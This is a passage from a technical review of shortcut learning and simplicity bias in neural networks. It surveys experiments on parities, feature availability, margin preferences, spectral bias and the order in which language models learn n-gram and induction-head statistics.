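Whether a network initially learns the shortcut faster than the core feature depends on how simple the shortcut is and how well it correlates with the label. For parities, the initial push on the shortcut's inputs equals the push for a fully predictive product of the same number of inputs, multiplied by the shortcut's correlation with the label. A product of two inputs that matches the label 90% of the time has a correlation of 0.8, so in the election example it gets a push of about 0.8 × 0.040 = 0.032,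 compared with 0.0004 for a core feature of four inputs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for a linearised network, where the shortcut is learned faster at first if its strength times its correlation exceeds the strength of the core feature.

In the experiments, shortcuts slowed the learning of the core feature, and simpler shortcuts slowed it more. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The delay hardly depended on the correlation until the shortcut was right about 80% of the time, and then it rose steeply. Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons: the shortcut may need a minimum correlation to get the larger gradient, and a strong shortcut may be harder for hidden units to unlearn. But the factor 1/(4f(1 − f)) already rises in much the same way. It is 1.04 for a shortcut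 that is right 60% of the time, 1.6 at 80%, 2.8 at 90% and 25 at 99%.

Even at 99%, the networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. This is the best evidence that premise 4 describes a delay, at least when new examples never run out. With a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many of the networks trained on parities never learned much of the core feature, and which ones did depended largely on their random starting weights. The shortcut argument therefore depends in large part on premise 5, that training ends too soon.

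On images made of two pictures, one for each feature, networks pretrained on a large image collection were much less sensitive to the shortcut's strength and simplicity than networks with random initial weights. Pretrained networks often have the core feature available from the start, so the shortcut has less of an advantage.

The choice of optimiser can also shrink the gap. Adam rescales the steps, so a small but consistent gradient can move a weight almost as fast as a large one. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with SGD on staircase functions, with a core feature of degree 8 and a one-bit shortcut that was right 90% of the time. They then froze the hidden units and trained a new output layer to recover each feature. The recovered core feature had a correlation of 0.87 with the true one after Adam and 0.51 after SGD. For the shortcut, the correlations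 were 0.36 after Adam and 0.78 after SGD.

Adam made no difference in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment with points in a plane, but a single coordinate was enough to classify every training example in that experiment. When the shortcut is imperfect, Adam helps only partly. On images that paired a vehicle with a digit that indicated the correct class 95% of the time, accuracy on the worst group rose from 0.8% with SGD to 14.2% with Adam.

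### Separate units and retained shortcuts

Units that learn the shortcut mostly keep it, so other units have to learn the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found that these were units that had not learned the shortcut early in training. Deeper networks showed a similar division. In an image network trained to tell land birds from water birds, 135 units mattered for recognising the bird and 72 for recognising the background, but only 6 mattered for both.

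When the shortcut was right about 60% of the time, the network gradually lost its shortcut units as it learned the core feature. When the shortcut was right more often, the network kept those units even after it had learned the core feature and they were no longer useful. This happened even with weight decay.

The loss accounts for this. Suppose the core units contribute c to every margin, and the shortcut units add s on the majority group and subtract it on the minority group. The average loss is then

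(1 − f) log(1 + e^(−(c+s))) + f log(1 + e^(−(c−s)))

For f = 0.1, the best value of s is 2.2 when c = 0. As c grows, the best s falls only to ½ log((1 − f)/f), or 1.1, so a positive weight on the shortcut still lowers the loss however well the network has learned the core feature. Until c exceeds s, the network gets the minority group wrong even though it has partly learned the core feature. After that, the shortcut no longer reduces accuracy.

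### Retraining the last layer

Such a network needs a better balance between features it already has. Last-layer retraining, also called Deep Feature Reweighting, refits only the output weights and freezes the rest of the network, usually on data in which the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time. The shortcut is uncorrelated with the label in such data, so its best weight is zero.

In Qiu and colleagues' parity networks, the average output weight was 1.53 for core units and 0.97 for shortcut units. Retraining on balanced data reduced these to 0.57 and 0.01. Retraining on the original, unbalanced data with a penalty on large weights also helped, but left the average for shortcut units at 0.16. The gain in accuracy was largest early in training, when the core feature was present but still weak.

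The method can't recover a feature that the hidden layers never learned. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) trained networks to name the object in pictures of cars, trucks, cats and dogs, each joined to a handwritten digit. In training, one digit appeared only with cars and cats and another only with trucks and dogs. A network that used the digit only had to tell vehicles from animals to name the object.

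The network learned to tell vehicles from animals, but almost nothing else about the objects. When Du mixed the digits freely at test time, it identified 49% of the objects correctly, but distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time. If a dog appeared with the digit that belonged to cars and cats, the network nearly always called it a cat. Retraining the last layer raised object accuracy to 68%, while a network trained without digits reached 88%. Because the digit always separated cats from dogs in the training data, the network had little need to learn to tell them apart by appearance.

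### Methods that rely on the shortcut coming first

Giving the minority examples more weight would restore the full push, but this requires knowing which examples they are. In the three-bit example, counting each of the four minority examples nine times would raise f from 0.1 to 0.5. The groups are usually unlabelled, so several methods try to infer them from the order of learning. The best known, Just Train Twice, trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

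This works if the first network has learned only the shortcut, because the examples it misclassifies are then exactly the minority group. When training stops therefore matters, and LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that it should not stop before the end of the growth phase they describe. A network stopped earlier may not yet follow the shortcut, so its errors are little help in identifying the groups.

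When the parities differ greatly in degree, there is a long period in which the network has learned only the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice identified the minority group well in that case and on several standard image benchmarks, where the shortcut is much simpler than the core feature.

With staircase functions, there may be no good time to stop training the first network. The core feature also has simple terms, so the network starts learning it at the same time as the shortcut, and its early errors come from both groups. Qiu and colleagues tested this with a shortcut of degree 10, a core feature of degree 14 and 60,000 examples. They scored each method's guess at the minority group by dividing the number of examples it shared with the true group by the number in either. The score stayed below 0.5 no matter when they stopped the first network. The same happened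 with images that had cats and dogs as the core feature and trucks and cars as the shortcut.

On the staircase data, the methods that guessed the minority group did worse than ordinary training because they put extra weight on the wrong examples. Their correlation with the core feature ended between −0.31 and 0.28, compared with 0.56 for ordinary training and 0.76 for training on balanced data. Last-layer retraining on balanced data, which does not depend on the order of learning, reached 0.62.

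## Causes of ease other than the number of steps

Most of the shortcuts discussed so far were also simpler to compute than the alternative, requiring one bit instead of a product, or one threshold instead of several. We can't tell from these experiments whether models learn the shortcut because it takes fewer operations or for some other reason. A better test makes both features equally easy to compute and varies something else.

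### Availability and predictivity

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fed images of coloured, textured shapes to untrained networks with random weights and tested how well a linear classifier could recover each property from the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on data in which two of these properties predicted the label perfectly, the networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. In some cases the less strongly represented property was harder to recover after training than before.

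Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it agrees with the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Their artificial data let them set the two independently. Each example has two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each has variance 1 and a mean of +μ or −μ, depending on the label, so its sign is a guess at the label. A predictivity of 0.9 requires μ = 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ = 1.04. The network sees a list of 100 numbers:

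x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random vectors of length 1. Raising α_s, which Hermann and colleagues call amplification, makes the shortcut a larger part of the input but doesn't change the number of operations, because a single weighted sum recovers either feature at any amplification.

Hermann and colleagues run each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. They measure how closely its answers follow the sign of z_s and subtract how closely they follow the sign of z_c. The resulting score is +1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. Because both features carry information about the label, even an optimal classifier uses the shortcut to some extent, so they subtract the optimal classifier's score from the network's to get the shortcut bias.

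When the two features were equally predictive, networks with eight layers relied more on the amplified one. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85, against 0.9 for the core feature, also produced a bias when it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity. But a network with a positive bias may still rely more on the core feature. With these predictivities, and a correlation of 0.6 between the features within each class, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and scores about −0.67. Bias is measured relative to that score, so a network relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature only when its bias exceeds about 0.67.

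At this setting, deeper networks had a larger bias. With equal predictivities and a ratio of 32, networks with nonlinear units, either ReLU (which turns negative sums into 0) or S-shaped tanh, were also more biased than networks with linear units.

Enlarging a feature in an image works like amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and an image network relied more on the larger object's colour, even when that object was less predictive and four times the size of the other. With photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, networks relied more on the bird when the experimenters enlarged it, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey. These manipulations changed what the networks used without changing the bird's shape, though a bird may also take more operations to recognise than a stretch of water.

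### The kernel account

Amplifying a feature speeds up learning in two ways. The gradient on a weight is proportional to the size of its input, and so is the effect of a given change in the weight on the output. The contribution of a feature with amplification α therefore grows at a rate proportional to α². If one feature is amplified 64 times as much as another, its contribution grows 4,096 times as fast.

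The neural tangent kernel extends this argument to nonlinear networks. For two examples x and x′, the kernel k(x, x′) gives the effect on the output for x of a small gradient step on x′. In extremely wide networks it hardly changes during training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* sets out what follows for the squared loss. The errors on the training examples split into separate patterns, called eigenvectors, each with its own eigenvalue λ. With learning rate η, each pattern shrinks on its own schedule:

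error at time t = initial error × e^(−ηλt)

In a linear network with two uncorrelated features, the error on each feature shrinks at a rate λ proportional to α², where α is the feature's amplification. If one feature's α is 64 times the other's, its error falls to 1% of its initial value while the other's is still at 99.9%.

This explains which feature comes first, but not which one the finished network uses. A linear network trained long enough on the squared loss gives the weaker input a weight 64 times as large and ends up with the same predictions as it would without amplification. Hermann and colleagues prove that in the wide-network limit a linear network has no availability bias, whereas a two-layer ReLU network does. The direction of the ReLU network's bias depends on the sign of

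(α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²)(α_s − α_c)

A positive value means a bias toward the more available feature. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, an amplification ratio above 1.24 is enough to favour the shortcut. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias. It also relies on a quadratic approximation of the exact kernel and assumes that examples of the same class lie close together.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* calls that last assumption risky because examples in real datasets are widely scattered, which affects the result. Suppose the data form clusters around perpendicular centres of length 1, where a cluster contains a share π of the examples and the average variance within clusters is v. The cluster's eigenvalue is then π + v, and the trained linear network gives its direction a weight of size π/(π + v). Clusters with 45% and 5% of the data get weights of 0.82 and 0.33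 when v = 0.1, but 0.998 and 0.98 when v = 0.001. The majority group gains an advantage from its size alone, but this advantage remains after training only if examples vary within clusters.

This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are unbiased. Hermann and colleagues count a network as biased only if it relies on a feature more than the optimal classifier does, and in the cluster example the best linear fit already favours the larger cluster.

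### A preference for large margins

A linear model can also rely more on a shortcut than on a core feature that is just as linear and always predicts the label correctly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute this to how gradient descent treats margins. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, larger weights always reduce the logistic loss further, so the weights keep growing. Their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all classifiers that give every example a margin of at least 1. According to *Position* (2026), theorists proved this for linear models and extended it to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number.

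In Puli and colleagues' example, the label y is +1 or −1 and the shortcut z agrees with it 90% of the time. The model has 300 inputs: 10z, y itself, and 298 random numbers with variance 1. A weight of 1 on y and 0 on the other inputs classifies every example correctly.

The reason the max-margin classifier does something else is easiest to see if only one of 1,000 training examples is an exception, with z different from y. Two of the possible solutions are:

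| solution | weight on 10z | weight on y | weights on the noise | sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| core feature only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| shortcut plus memorised exception | 0.15 | 0 | about 0.008 each | about 0.04 |

In the second solution, the shortcut gives every ordinary example a margin of 1.5 and the exception a margin of −1.5. The noise weights, which correct the exception, equal its 298 noise values times its label times 0.0084. The squares of the noise values add up to about 298, so the exception's margin rises by 2.5, to 1. The noise in the other examples is unrelated, so it typically moves their margins by only about 0.14, and they all stay above 1. This solution doesn't use the core feature, and its sum of squared weights is about 4% of the core solution's. The weight on y in the max-margin classifier can therefore be at most about 0.2.

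With 90% agreement there are about 100 exceptions, which makes memorising them harder, but Puli and colleagues found that the shortcut still dominated. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of around 10⁻⁹. Even after 50,000 training passes, its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which z agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It correctly classified about 90% of the test examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those in which it disagreed. Their theorem covers cases with few exceptions, enough noise inputs for each exception, and a large enough factor in place of the 10. It can apply even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, as it does here.

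Memorisation may have kept the shortcut in place in the same way in Shah and colleagues' experiments, where the noise inputs make memorising easy.

The factor of 10 is a form of amplification, but amplification caused little bias in Hermann and colleagues' linear networks. They used the squared loss, and their inputs contained no separate noise. In Puli and colleagues' data, the squared loss would lead to the core feature, because only that feature can give every example exactly the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that when there are more examples than input dimensions, any linear classifier with equal margins must use only the core feature.

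They therefore tested four losses that penalise overly large margins, including the penalty on squared outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed. Averaged over two runs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on bird photographs, and from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% on classifying toxic comments. Accuracy on the worst group also improved when they tuned the methods without knowing the groups.

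But controlling margins doesn't remove every cause. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* shows that adding the output penalty to the squared loss doesn't change the relative weights of a linear model's features. With a very strong penalty, the logistic loss gives the same relative weights. If no feature fits the data exactly and the majority forms a larger cluster, the model still leans toward the majority's feature.

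### Spectral bias and the choice of architecture

Networks also tend to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, which is called spectral bias. For example, they typically fit sin(x) before sin(10x). A network built from sine units can represent either function with one unit by changing a single weight, while a ReLU network needs many more straight segments for sin(10x) than for sin(x). A function's frequency is therefore a different measure from the number of operations needed to compute it, and how hard a given frequency is to learn depends on the network's units.

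Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the source of such preferences in untrained networks. They drew random weights, computed the network's output on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by its average frequency, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. ReLU networks almost always produced simple functions, regardless of depth or the size of the weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, made the functions simpler.

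These preferences carried over to trained networks. In one task, the input was a list of integers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label change more often as the sum increases, but the procedure for computing the label is the same. ReLU networks generalised only when the divisor was 10. With 7 and 4, they fitted the training data but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other units solved all three versions after Teney and colleagues multiplied the values entering each unit by a suitable constant.

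The same constant changed which of two cues a network used. Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band beside images of handwritten digits and made the target proportional to both the colour and the digit. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, networks learned the colour more easily when the constant was small and the digit more easily when it was intermediate. A large constant made them worse at recognising the digit than an intermediate one did. The cues stayed the same throughout, so any ranking of the two by simplicity has to specify the architecture. These were small networks, however. Some types of unit also failed the arithmetic task at every setting, so matching the complexity a network is biased towards to that of the target is not enough for good generalisation.

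### Learned equally well, represented unequally

A feature can dominate a network's hidden layers even when the network learns another feature just as well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition between features by giving each its own output. One output had to copy an input bit, and another had to give the parity of four other bits. The networks got both right on new data, but the single bit accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer than the parity did. The single bit's share grew fastest while the networks were learning the parity.

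Further experiments separated several causes:

- **Learning order.** Training on the parity first narrowed the gap without closing it.
- **Complexity.** A network can compute a parity in several ways, which leave different traces. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four relevant bits, and had also trained the parity first, the gap disappeared.
- **Frequency.** Features present in 10% of the examples took up less of the variation than equally hard features present in 50%.
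- **Position.** In transformers that gave their answers in sequence, the features they had to report earlier generally took up more of the variation.

In image networks, the feature learned first wasn't always the one represented most strongly. Networks with and without residual connections both learned colour fastest and shape slowest, but those without residual connections represented colour most strongly, while those with them represented shape most strongly. This reversal disappeared in a different task with several objects per image.

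These measurements show what a network stores but not what it uses to produce its answers. The direction for parity accounted for only a small share of the variation in the hidden layer, yet when the experimenters shifted the layer along that direction, the parity output flipped while the copied bit stayed the same. Even if a shortcut accounts for most of the variation in the hidden layers, that is weak evidence that the network's answers depend on it.

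### Noisy inputs and simpler traps

When inputs are noisy, a simpler function can do better on the training task than the function that produced the labels. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from clean bits and then flipped each input bit with probability p. They trained networks on the noisy inputs and tested on clean inputs whether the networks had learned the original function.

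Transformers often learned the product of four bits out of 20, and did so more often than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input in sequence. Transformers also learned the majority vote of three or five bits. The median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs on these majority votes at moderate noise levels.

A preference for simple functions can steer a network away from a feature only if a simpler function also predicts the label. A common measure of simplicity is sensitivity, the average number of input bits whose flip would change the output, with lower values meaning simpler functions. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that transformers favour low-sensitivity functions more than LSTMs do. The product of four bits has sensitivity 4, the highest possible for a function of four bits, but no simpler function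 predicts its label. At p = 0.1, the product of the noisy bits still matches the label about 70% of the time, and no other function of the noisy input does better.

Most functions have such an alternative once there is enough noise. One example is the rule "output 1 if at least two of these four bits are 1" when each bit is flipped with probability 0.32. If the noisy input contains exactly one 1, the clean input still has a 54% chance of having had at least two, so the best guess is 1. The best predictor outputs 0 only when all four noisy bits are 0. Its sensitivity is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the original rule. Transformers trained on this task typically failed to learn the original rule.

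The same happened with most of 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits. The transformers were close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but were often wrong on clean data. They may have learned the simpler function because it was simpler, or because it was usually also more accurate on the noisy data, in which case any good learner would have learned it.

Peters and colleagues separated the two by using a function for which a much less sensitive alternative did about equally well on the noisy data. Transformers learned the alternative. LSTMs also failed to learn the original function, but because they memorised the training data. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, some transformers learned the original function, though only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. On the four-bit rule, where the simpler function was clearly more accurate,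 the extra term mostly didn't help. The noise levels were high, and it is unclear whether text contains anything comparable.

### What nesting accounts for

Nesting is the closest to multi-step computation of the factors that Hermann and colleagues varied. They passed the core feature through up to several layers of a random network with steep tanh units before adding it to the input, so a trained network had to undo those layers to recover it. The shortcut feature had the same amplification but no extra layers, and the trained networks preferred it. This supports the view that the number of steps can matter even when the signals are the same size. But the result is an average over three runs, and the extra steps may not be the only cause, because the random layers also change how abruptly the input responds to the feature.

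An earlier experiment by Hermann and Lampinen provides similar evidence. They gave five-layer networks a linear feature and an XOR feature (the parity of two bits), each in its own half of a 32-bit input. The networks preferred the linear feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the XOR feature matched it 90% of the time. XOR takes an extra step to compute, but like any parity it also has a weak early gradient, so either could explain the preference. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of a similar task, the shortcut's advantage came from a head start in the weights.

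The number of steps can't explain the effect of amplification, or why deeper networks had a larger bias in those experiments, because both features were one weighted sum away from the input. It also doesn't explain the advantage of large clusters or Puli and colleagues' example, where the model reads the core feature directly from one input. Teney and colleagues' arithmetic task took the same steps for every divisor, yet ReLU networks solved only one version. Frequency and output position affected hidden layers even though the features were equally complex. In the trap experiment, the alternative was less sensitive, but it didn't necessarily take fewer steps.

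The same feature can be easier or harder to learn depending on the training data and the architecture. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers for 10,000 steps on the parity of nine out of 18 bits. With 8,000 different examples, each repeated many times, test accuracy was 75.7%. With 80,000 examples, it was 50.1%, because the transformer hadn't yet fitted even the training data. Training on the larger set for ten times as many steps raised test accuracy to 100%.

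Paren also tested whether easy cues keep networks from using a harder feature that always predicts the label. Each input contained five short parities that matched the label 60% of the time and one longer parity that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, transformers and ordinary fully connected networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the long parity when it covered ten or more bits. When the weak cues were only two bits long, the networks struggled only when the long parity covered 14 bits. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the fully connected networks improved, while the transformers often did worse. The two kinds of network also differed in size, learning rate and regularisation, so the contrast may not be due to architecture alone. In a simpler test with two parities and at least 80,000 examples, both kinds always learned to use the more predictive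 parity.

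## The order in which language models learn local and longer-range patterns

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks. Language models allow a test on real data, because they train by predicting the next word of ordinary text. The previous word is often a good cue, but words further back are sometimes a better one. Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can see which patterns the model learned first.

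### From single words to longer patterns

Suppose a model has to predict the last word of "Madrid is located in Spain". The crudest method ignores the context and guesses a word that is common everywhere, such as "the". This uses unigram statistics, the frequencies of single words. Bigram statistics give the frequency of each word after the word just before it, and after "in" the best guess is still "the". Trigram statistics use the two preceding words, "located in", which makes place names more likely. Only 5-gram statistics take in "Madrid". In general, an n-gram model estimates

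P(next word | previous n − 1 words) = count of all n words together / count of the first n − 1

In an n-gram, n determines both how many words the pattern joins and how far back it reaches. Skip-grams are patterns with gaps, such as "Madrid … Spain", which joins only two words even though they are four positions apart.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) used the term "distributional simplicity bias" for a tendency to learn low-order statistics of the data before high-order ones. The image networks in the paper first classified images by average pixel values and by how pairs of pixels vary together, and used more complex statistics only later.

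Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* that the corresponding statistics for text are n-gram frequencies. Suppose one input is 1 if the fourth word is "in", another is 1 if the fifth word is "Spain", and each is 0 otherwise. Their product is 1 only when both words occur, so its average is the frequency of the pair. A bigram frequency is the average of a product of two inputs, and a trigram frequency is the average of a product of three. In text, unlike in parity, the lower-order averages usually carry some information about the answer, so longer patterns should be learnable step by step, as in a staircase function.

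### Four ways to measure what a model has learned

Belrose and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They measured the models' loss on random text generated from n-gram models. Bigram text, for example, has realistic frequencies for neighbouring pairs of tokens but no patterns longer than that, so they used the loss on it to measure how well Pythia had learned bigrams. The loss on unigram text reached its minimum first, followed by the loss on bigram text, both between about 64 and 256 training steps. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, probably because the models had begun to predict longer patterns that the random text didn't contain.

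Later in training the losses fell again. By then the loss also decreased from the beginning of a text to its end, which suggests that the models were picking up the statistics of the text they were processing. A low loss on bigram text therefore has a different cause at step 100,000 than at step 200.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) correlated the probabilities that more than 1,400 model checkpoints gave to words in real sentences with those from n-gram models. The correlation peaked later in training for longer n-grams, and the correlation with shorter ones then fell. The Mamba and RWKV architectures, which don't use a transformer's attention, followed the same course, so the order does not depend on attention.

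Neither study covered skip-grams. Rende, Gerace and colleagues included them in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) by making "clones" of a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each clone keeps only the interactions among a limited number of words, which can be anywhere in the passage. They made the clones with simplified transformers whose depth sets this limit. One layer captures interactions between two words, two layers among three, and three layers among five. They then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the real articles and tested it on the clones. For about 20 passes over the data, its loss was similar on all of them. After about 60 passes, the loss had stopped improving on clones that keep only interactions among a few words, but it was still falling on clones that keep interactions among more words.

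A clone can link distant words, so this result is about how many words a pattern connects. It doesn't show that transformers learn nearby pairs before distant ones.

In a smaller experiment, Rende and colleagues traced the order to the gradients. They generated sequences from a rule that involves four tokens at a time and trained a simplified three-layer transformer on them. The loss plateaued first at the lowest value possible with two-token interactions, then at the lowest possible with three. At first, only the last layer's weights changed. That layer receives the input directly through a skip connection, so it can learn two-token interactions by itself. The earlier layers affect the prediction only through later ones, and in the two-layer version they analysed, the gradient on the first layer is zero if all weights start at zero.

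Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for a small set of weights that reproduces bigram predictions when all other weights, except those that encode and decode words, are set to zero. In models with up to a billion weights, about 10 million were enough for a correlation above 0.95 with bigram predictions. Most of these weights were in the first feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately.

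In Pythia 1B, the subnetwork reproduced bigrams most efficiently around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams. The model therefore continued to learn bigrams after its output had moved away from them. However, the search also finds subnetworks in untrained models that reproduce bigrams, though less accurately.

### A common pair against the context

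In "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the last word suggests "the", while the context suggests "Mary". Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, built an artificial task with this conflict:

1. The vocabulary has N = 65 ordinary tokens and one generic token, which plays the part of "the". One of the ordinary tokens is the trigger, which plays the part of "to".
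2. For each sequence, a random draw picks one ordinary token as the answer, the counterpart of "Mary".
3. Whenever the trigger occurs, the next token is the answer half the time and the generic token half the time.
4. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict what comes next.

The pair "trigger, generic token" is the same in every sequence, so a model can store it in its weights. The answer changes from sequence to sequence, so the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the trigger in the same sequence and copy the token that followed it.

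A two-layer transformer learned the common pair, the trigger followed by the generic token, within a few steps. It then slowly learned to copy the answer. In the trained model, the second attention layer attended to places where the answer followed the trigger, but not to those where the generic token did. The second feed-forward layer stored the common pair. When Chen and colleagues removed that layer, the model predicted the answer with a probability of about 0.98, although half its training labels had been the generic token.

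To explain why the feed-forward layer learns the pair, they analysed the first gradient step of a simpler model with one linear feed-forward layer and one attention layer, whose trainable weights all start at zero. The feed-forward layer receives the last token, which is always the trigger, so every example labelled with the generic token strengthens the same association between the two. When half the labels are the generic token, this step raises its score above all others by about 0.5 times the step size.

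The attention layer starts by averaging all tokens in the sequence equally. What it learns from one sequence carries over to another only to the extent that their averages overlap, and this overlap is of order 1/N. Its signal for the generic token is therefore about N times weaker than the feed-forward layer's, and random variation between sequences easily hides it. Up to logarithmic factors, the feed-forward layer gets a reliable signal from a batch of constant size, while the attention layer needs about N examples. As in parity, larger steps would amplify the noise along with the signal.

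Gradient noise thus explains which layer stores the pair, but the delay in copying the answer has another cause. At the start, the attention layer copies nothing useful, so changing where it attends doesn't affect the loss, and the weights that control this have zero gradient. A second theorem shows that once the layer has learned to copy tokens, the gradient directs its attention to positions just after the trigger, and more to those with the answer than to those with the generic token. But this theorem assumes unlimited examples, and the preferences it guarantees after one step are only of order 1/N³ and 1/N⁴.

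Pythia 1B learned in a similar order. On 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John, it mostly predicted "the" between steps 10 and 1,000, and began to favour the correct name after about step 2,000. Chen and colleagues did not remove whole layers from this model. They simplified some of its feed-forward weight matrices by keeping only their largest components. For "Madrid is located in", this had a large effect:

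| next word | full model | after simplification |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| "Spain" | 0.079 | 0.300 |

In the sentences with names, the correct name went from 2.3 times as likely as "the" to 12.3 times. The information needed for the answer was thus already in the model, but the common continuation partly hid it. It would be wrong to call "the" an error, however, because it can begin a correct answer such as "the centre of Spain". (The full model actually continued with "the north of Spain".)

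Weakening these associations doesn't always help either. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same treatment raised the accuracy of the model Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With the usual eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 56.0% to 53.8%.

### When the simpler statistic delays the better one

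These results show that models learn the common pair first, but not that this slows them down in learning the answer (premise 4 of the shortcut argument). Testing that premise requires a comparison with data in which the simple pattern is useless.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, made this comparison with Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence rather than memorise them.

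In the sequence A B A B A B A, there are four As and three Bs, so a model that counts single symbols gives A a higher probability than B of coming next. A model that counts pairs favours B, because B followed A all three times. If all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability that B comes next is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

A two-layer transformer can count pairs with a circuit called an induction head. In the first layer, each position attends to the symbol before it. In the second layer, the last position attends to positions whose preceding symbol matches the current one, and reads the symbols there. The second step needs the result of the first, so counting pairs (the bigram solution) is a multi-step feature, while counting single symbols needs only one averaging step.

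Edelman and colleagues compared the transformer's predictions with each of these methods during training. At first the transformer gave all symbols the same probability. It then predicted from the counts of single symbols, and after a plateau switched quickly to counting pairs. When they changed the training chains so that single-symbol counts were useless, the transformer learned to count pairs sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain. For example, in a two-symbol chain that switches with the same probability from either symbol, both symbols are equally common in the long run, but the current one still helps predict the next.

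This is fairly direct evidence for premise 4 in a transformer, although changing the chains may also have made the pairs easier to learn in other ways. The result contrasts with staircase functions, where simple terms speed up learning. One likely reason is that the early terms of a staircase identify inputs that the later terms need, whereas counting single symbols doesn't teach the first layer to look one position back.

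### Frequency or complexity

Local patterns are also more frequent, which could explain most of the results on natural text. An n-gram can't occur more often than a shorter one it contains, so "located in" can't occur more often than "in". A pattern that occurs in a tenth as many examples contributes about a tenth as much to the average gradient. Networks that learned patterns in an order based only on frequency would therefore show much the same order.

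*Position* raises the possibility that the real bias is toward patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that the world, or the way people collect data, may favour patterns that low-order statistics can describe. The same could be true of spectral bias. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that word frequency is the main predictor of the order in which language models learn words, which fits a bias toward frequent patterns.

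In the task of Chen and colleagues, whether the local pattern is more frequent depends on what counts as a pattern. The rules "predict the generic token" and "copy the answer" are each right half the time, but the trigger occurs with the generic token 65 times as often as with any particular answer. This ambiguity matters less for the Markov chains of Edelman and colleagues, because a model can use either single-symbol counts or pair counts at every position. Models learned to use single-symbol counts first, even though pair counts give better predictions, so frequency is unlikely to explain the order there.

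In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a mixture of first-order chains, where the next symbol depends on the previous one, and third-order chains, where it depends on the previous three. They varied the share of first-order sequences from 10% to 90%. They judged what a model had learned by how closely its predictions on new sequences matched bigram counts or four-symbol counts.

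The models learned to use bigram counts on first-order sequences even when those sequences were rare. But the rarer third-order sequences were, the longer the models took to learn to use four-symbol counts, and when the imbalance was strong they tended to make bigram-like predictions instead. Doubling the batch size from 32 to 64, which puts more third-order sequences in each step, partly offset the effect of their rarity.

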